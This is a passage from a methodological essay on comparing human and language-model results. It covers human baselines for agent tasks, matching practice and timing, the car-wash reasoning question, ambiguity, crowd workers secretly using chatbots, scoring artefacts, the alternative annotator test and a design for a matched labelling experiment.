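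A human arm would need people who do this kind of work professionally, such as software developers for SWE-Bench Pro. They would have the same files and tools as the agents, the same warning that information might be missing, and the same simulated user to question. The same tests would score their work. Each person should see only one version of a task, since anyone who had read the complete request would know what the reduced one left out.

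Let $F$ be success with the full request and $D$ success after deletion. The quantity of interest is how much more the agents lose than people do:

$$(F_{\text{agents}} - D_{\text{agents}}) - (F_{\text{people}} - D_{\text{people}}).$$

On MCP-Atlas, the agents' scores fell from 96% to 44%, a loss of 52 points. If skilled people's scores fell from 90% to 40%, the agents' loss would be only two points larger, which would suggest that the request had become nearly impossible to complete without help. If people's scores fell only from 90% to 80%, the agents' loss would be 42 points larger. This would mean that the files or ordinary professional knowledge were enough to fill most of the gaps, and that the agents missed what people noticed. A third group of people who could ask questions would show how much of any remaining loss they could recover, and how much their questions would burden the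 user.

Such an experiment would be expensive. With 100 human attempts at each version, the margin of error on people's loss could be as large as 14 points, and reducing it to 10 would take about 200 attempts at each. The short office tasks would be more practical to start with than SWE-Clar's projects. Researchers could also first have professionals read each reduced request, inspect the files and say what they think is missing. That would cost much less than having them do the work, and would define a critical omission in a way that doesn't change whenever a new model comes out.

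## Making human and model results comparable

Adding a human arm to the deletion studies would help only if people and agents faced the same test. Most experiments that include both test them differently in at least one way. These differences can all be remedied, though each remedy has a drawback.

### Preparation, memory and time

People in an experiment usually get an explanation and a practice round, while a model gets a prompt. This difference matters for nested sentences such as "The teacher the student the driver hit saw is happy", which people find very hard. An earlier study found that models, like people, judge such sentences ungrammatical, which suggests that they share a human limitation. But *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (Hardt, 2025) found that GPT-4 stayed accurate even with three or four levels of nesting, which suggests that the best models don't have this limitation.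 According to Hardt's poster, GPT-4 did this when given five examples.

The examples may not be the whole explanation. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) points out that earlier studies used different models, sentences and prompts. The study therefore tested people and 31 models on the same material. Each person did two practice items before a single test item, and the models saw worked examples that did not contain the difficult structures. On doubly nested sentences, people answered 32.3% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 98% correctly.

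The test conditions still differed for people and models. People saw each sentence one word at a time, at half a second per word, and couldn't go back. They then had five seconds to answer, and a missing answer counted as wrong. The models had access to the whole sentence. The human procedure is a sensible way to study how people process language as it arrives, but 32.3% is not an estimate of how many people could work out the sentence on paper.

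Time may matter just as much for sentences that invite a wrong reading, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". People correctly answered "no" to only 13.3% of questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?", well below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5 scored 32% with little reasoning and 55 percentage points higher with a lot of reasoning. People had no similar chance to reconsider. Letting them reread would make the comparison fairer, but the test would no longer measure comprehension in real time.

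Examples can also mislead. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024), models learned to use a rating scale from five examples of a slightly different task. Removing the examples lowered accuracy by 3 to 14 points for four chat models but raised it by 6 to 9 points for three others. Practice items pose a further risk in an experiment on ambiguity because they provide evidence about the task. An AmbiBench participant who saw a practice sentence about a dog in a museum, with its letter, would know which rule to use. Practice items should therefore use an unrelated pair of rules.

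Memory is easier to equalise between people and models. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024), people answered four questions in a row and saw the correct answer after each. The researchers kept the earlier questions and answers in the model's prompt so that it had the same information a participant would remember.

People and models can receive identical instructions and still face different tasks. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared 50 people with a set of models under matching instructions, but the people played a graphical game in a live competition and the models played a text version. A difference in scores could therefore come from the graphics or the players' motivation. Matching conditions can also make the human task less realistic, as when Nakamura and colleagues barred their coders from conferring.

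Researchers can check whether preparation affects results before they try to equalise it. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) reports a trial of five prompting strategies, each run three times. Results varied no more between strategies than between runs of the same strategy, so the main study used a plain prompt without examples, which was closest to what people saw. To run the same check on people, researchers would need to recruit one group with practice and another without.

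### Ten thousand people and ten runs

Similar averages can hide very different behaviour. In a question that spread online in early 2026, somebody wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose "drive" and that GPT-5 did so in 7 of 10 runs, and concludes that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average human.

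The test comes from Opper, which sells access to models and tools for adding context to prompts. The article recommends adding context as a remedy, so Opper has a commercial interest in the result, though it has published the data from every run.

Each person answered once, so the 71.5% describes a population and doesn't measure how reliable any individual is. At least three kinds of population would produce that figure.

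| Invented population | Chooses "drive" | Would repeat their own answer | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.5% always say "drive", the rest always say "walk" | 71.5% | 100% | 59% |
| 57% pick at random, the rest always say "drive" | 71.5% | 71.5% | 59% |
| Everyone says "drive" with probability 0.715 | 71.5% | 59% | 59% |

Only the last population resembles GPT-5, a single system that changes its answer between runs. The middle population is quite possible here, since Wunderlich says the participants had two buttons and no time to think. But the models had to write down their reasoning.

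Asking people again would separate the three cases, but they may remember their first answer, and some won't return if the researcher waits until they have forgotten it. A model's run is easy to repeat, so there is little reason to stop at ten. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 93%. About 320 runs would narrow the margin to five percentage points either way.

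It would be fairer to compare 10,000 people with many models. Across all 53 models, the answer was "drive" in 106 of 530 runs, or 20%. Five models answered "drive" in every run, 33 never did, and the other 15 did in some runs. About two thirds of the variance in the answers is between models, and one third is between runs of the same model. Even a large set of models is an imperfect match for a human population, because models from the same developer have much in common.

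Results also vary by question, so a model's result on one question reveals little about how it will do on others. Claude Opus 4.6 answered one question correctly in all ten runs, but it avoided the trap in only 44.5% of the 1,145 items that Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* The best of their 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided it in 54.8%. The items describe plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include distracting numbers. The researchers kept items that had made a strong model fail, so these scores don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

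The surrounding prompt can also change a model's result from failure in every run to success in every run. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times in each of six set-ups. The model scored 0% with the bare question, 85% when instructed to set out the situation and the task before answering, and 100% when given further context as well. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% with the same kind of instruction alone, but 0% to 30% when the instruction was part of a longer prompt.

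Systematically varying a question reveals more than repeating it. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on six wordings of the question and also varied the distance. Six of the models preferred walking under all six wordings, so their error was systematic, not due to chance. A model that understood that the trip required the car would choose to drive at any distance. Instead, every model's preference depended on distance in much the same way as for a trip to a coffee shop, with a roughly constant shift towards driving. The models treated the need for the car as one consideration among several rather than as a requirement.

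The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving under all six wordings, but in Wunderlich's test it chose driving in only one of ten runs. The distance was 100 metres in *The Model Says Walk* and 50 in Wunderlich's test. *The Model Says Walk* also compares the probabilities of the two answers, while Wunderlich collected written answers. Either difference could explain the reversal.

### When one reading replaces several

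The car-wash question has a right answer, but variation between people matters more when several readings are legitimate, because researchers then also want to reproduce the spread of answers. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, worry that models reduce terms with several legitimate meanings to a single one. One of their cases is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", a phrase in a state law.

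People, like models, settle on one meaning when a task is ambiguous. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ because one system applies its interpretation at enormous scale, users tend to take its answer as final, and there is no recognised procedure for contesting it. They accept that a model often has to choose an interpretation to be useful. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

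To measure this, an experimenter would need to separate variation between people from variation between runs of a model. Suppose that 60% of librarians read the phrase narrowly and 40% read it broadly. A model that always reads it narrowly removes the broad reading from the catalogue. A model that reads it narrowly in 60% of its runs matches the librarians' average, but its readings vary at random, whereas a librarian may hold a considered view. Each user still sees one answer with no hint of the other, and the same book might pass in one run and fail in the next.

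The better test is to check whether a single answer mentions the other reading, as Testoni and colleagues did with their photographs. Scoring this takes more work than scoring a choice between two labels, because someone has to decide what counts as a mention.

### Who the people are

"Human performance" could mean the performance of bored crowd workers, students or specialists, and the right group to test depends on the claim. A company that wants to replace paid annotators should compare the model with the annotators it would otherwise hire. A claim that nobody could follow an instruction should be tested on people who know the subject.

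Readers need to know which group of people a human result comes from. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting how developers test models on chemistry and biology, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. It also calls for any differences between the human and model tests, or a justification if there is no human baseline. These details would help readers weigh objections, such as that AmbiBench's participants may have been tired. Reporting them takes little effort, but it doesn't correct for an unsuitable sample.

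A newer problem is that participants may ask a chatbot for the answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two websites, Prolific and Mechanical Turk, in the summer of 2025. It flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk for pasting in outside text in suspicious ways or admitting to using AI. The flags aren't proof, and some people may have reported AI use by clicking at random, but the gap between the websites is too large for such errors to explain.

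Direct observation suggests a lower rate on Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with 712,930 submissions they had made there. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over more than three years. The 1% figure covers every kind of study, while Xu and Malkin's survey included open-ended questions that are easy to hand to a chatbot. The figure also leaves out other AI services, which most of the 408 used.

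Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, 5% of them (21 people) accounted for 64% of the cases. A website that could identify those people would remove most of the problem. Detection has had little success so far, since researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

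AI use biases a comparison in a predictable direction. Let $h$ be people's true accuracy, $m$ the model's, and $c$ the share of "human" answers that really come from an equally accurate model. The measured gap is

$$m - \big[(1-c)h + cm\big] = (1-c)(m-h).$$

A true gap of 20 points would appear as 19.8 points if $c$ is 1%, 18.4 if it is 8%, and only 3.3 if it is 83.7%. People would seem to think like models because many of the answers came from models. On an ambiguous item, the model answers would probably also favour one reading and hide some of the disagreement between people.

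This is hard to prevent. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected AI use in at least 27.5% of responses, and 29.4% of responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. On Prolific, they flagged nobody in a group of 50 whom they had asked not to use AI, but they flagged only 8% of the ordinary group, so the difference could be due to chance. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in better-paid and longer tasks, even though higher pay is a common remedy for inattention. Supervised sessions are the safest option, but the sample is smaller and less varied.

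Many researchers may not notice when crowd workers submit AI-written responses. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers had seen such responses. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had.

Removing suspicious or careless participants creates a smaller imbalance. A study that drops people who fail an attention check but keeps every model run compares attentive people with models at their worst as well as their best. Researchers can set the exclusion rules in advance and report results with and without the excluded people, as Webson and colleagues did for their fastest participants.

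### When the scoring causes the difference

A human marker would accept "drive, obviously" as a correct answer, but a program that looks for the single word "drive" might mark it wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from such scoring. They gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 wordings that kept the task the same. They scored the results with conventional automatic methods, such as matching the text of an answer or comparing the probabilities of the options, and then with another model that judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one.

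Under conventional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point with the model judge.

The table shows how consistently the 12 wordings ranked four open-weight models. A value of 1 means every wording gave the same ranking. For the last column, human annotators marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each set.

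| Question set | Ranking consistency, conventional scoring | Ranking consistency, model judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording is largely an artefact of scoring. Their conclusion is convincing for average accuracy, but the last column supports a weaker one for individual answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, nearly half of the questions had at least one rewording that changed whether the answer was correct. The models always produced their most probable output, so randomness between runs can't explain this. The average stayed almost the same because some answers improved and others got worse.

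The result also doesn't mean that the effects of ambiguity are artefacts, because all 12 wordings described the same task. When a new wording changes what the user seems to want, a different answer may be correct.

Scoring doesn't always require a model judge. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the conventional method recognised equivalent formulas, and its rankings were as consistent as the judge's (both 0.96). For a comparison with people, the same method must score everybody's answers, without information about who wrote them. A judge can make mistakes, so people should check a sample by hand.

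### The alternative annotator test

For labelling tasks without an answer key, researchers often want to know whether a model agrees with people well enough to replace one of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical procedure for deciding this:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the model.
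2. Leave out one person. On each item, compare how many of the remaining people the model agrees with and how many the left-out person agrees with.
3. Count the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the left-out person ($\rho^f$), and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model ($\rho^h$). Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the model is. The suggested values are 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
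5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose Mia, Noor, Oskar and the model each label the same 100 items X or Y. The model's label differs from all three people's labels on 10 items. It differs from only Mia's on 12 items, only Noor's on 6 and only Oskar's on 2.

| Left out | Model closer | Person closer | Tied | $\rho^f$ | $\rho^h$ | p-value, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | p-value, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
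|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 12 | 10 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.006 | below 0.001 |
| Noor | 6 | 10 | 84 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.07 | below 0.001 |
| Oskar | 2 | 10 | 88 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.28 | below 0.001 |

If the three are crowd workers, the model beats only Mia and fails the test. If they are experts, it beats all three with the same labels, although it agrees with the group less well than Noor and Oskar do. "Passing" therefore means that the model is good enough for its price. Calderon and colleagues tested four models with a range of values for $\varepsilon$. The models passed on nearly every dataset when $\varepsilon$ was above 0.3 and failed on nearly every one when it was below 0.05.

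The test can miss a model's weaknesses when instructions are ambiguous. With two labels and three annotators, a model can lose to the left-out person only on items where all three people agree. On divided items, if the two remaining people disagree, either label matches one of them, so the model and the left-out person tie. If the two agree, the left-out person dissented, so the model wins if it sides with the majority and ties if it also dissents.

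In the invented example at the start, Ana and Bo follow the animal rule and Cem follows the outdoor rule. If the outdoor rule is the intended one, a model that follows it labels every disambiguating sentence correctly, and a model that follows the animal rule labels every one incorrectly. Yet neither model ever loses a comparison, so both get a perfect $\rho^f$ of 1 against each person and pass the test, which therefore doesn't distinguish between them.

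Strong disagreement between annotators can also make the test harder to pass, because it makes the comparisons noisier. Calderon and colleagues see this as useful, since researchers may notice unclear guidelines after a failure. They also recommend always reporting how well the annotators agree, because weak annotators can make a model look good by comparison.

The test also has a version for cases with a single trusted expert, which compares how closely the model and the other annotators match the expert's labels. If the expert is the person who wrote the instructions, this version does measure success at the intended task. That person would have to label 50 to 100 items, and might find that the instructions don't settle some of them.

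### A design for a matched experiment

The following design applies these remedies to a labelling task with two plausible rules, like those in AmbiBench.

1. Write a clear and an ambiguous version of each instruction for several pairs of rules. Intend each rule equally often, and have the author label every item. Mix disambiguating items with ordinary ones.
2. Randomly assign 400 people to four groups of 100, so that half see each version and half of those get two practice items from an unrelated pair of rules. Give the models the same instructions and the same practice.
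3. Have everyone label 20 items one at a time, without feedback or a time limit. Keep earlier items and answers on the screen for people and in the prompt for models.
4. For each item, ask for one label and then whether the other label would also be reasonable, so that a forced choice doesn't hide a second reading.
5. Ask people to label the items again two weeks later. Run each model 100 times per version, and include models from several developers.
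6. Supervise a random quarter of the people by video. If their results differ from everyone else's, inattention or AI use is a likely reason.
7. Score all answers with one method that ignores who gave them, and check 100 by hand.
8. Report how often participants follow each rule, with separate figures for variation between people, between a person's two sessions, between models, between runs and between items.

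At $12 an hour, a half-hour session and a 15-minute follow-up for 400 people would cost $3,600, before fees and supervision. Leaving out the groups without practice would halve the cost. Cancelling the follow-up would save only a third, and the researchers could no longer distinguish people who hold different views from people who are guessing.
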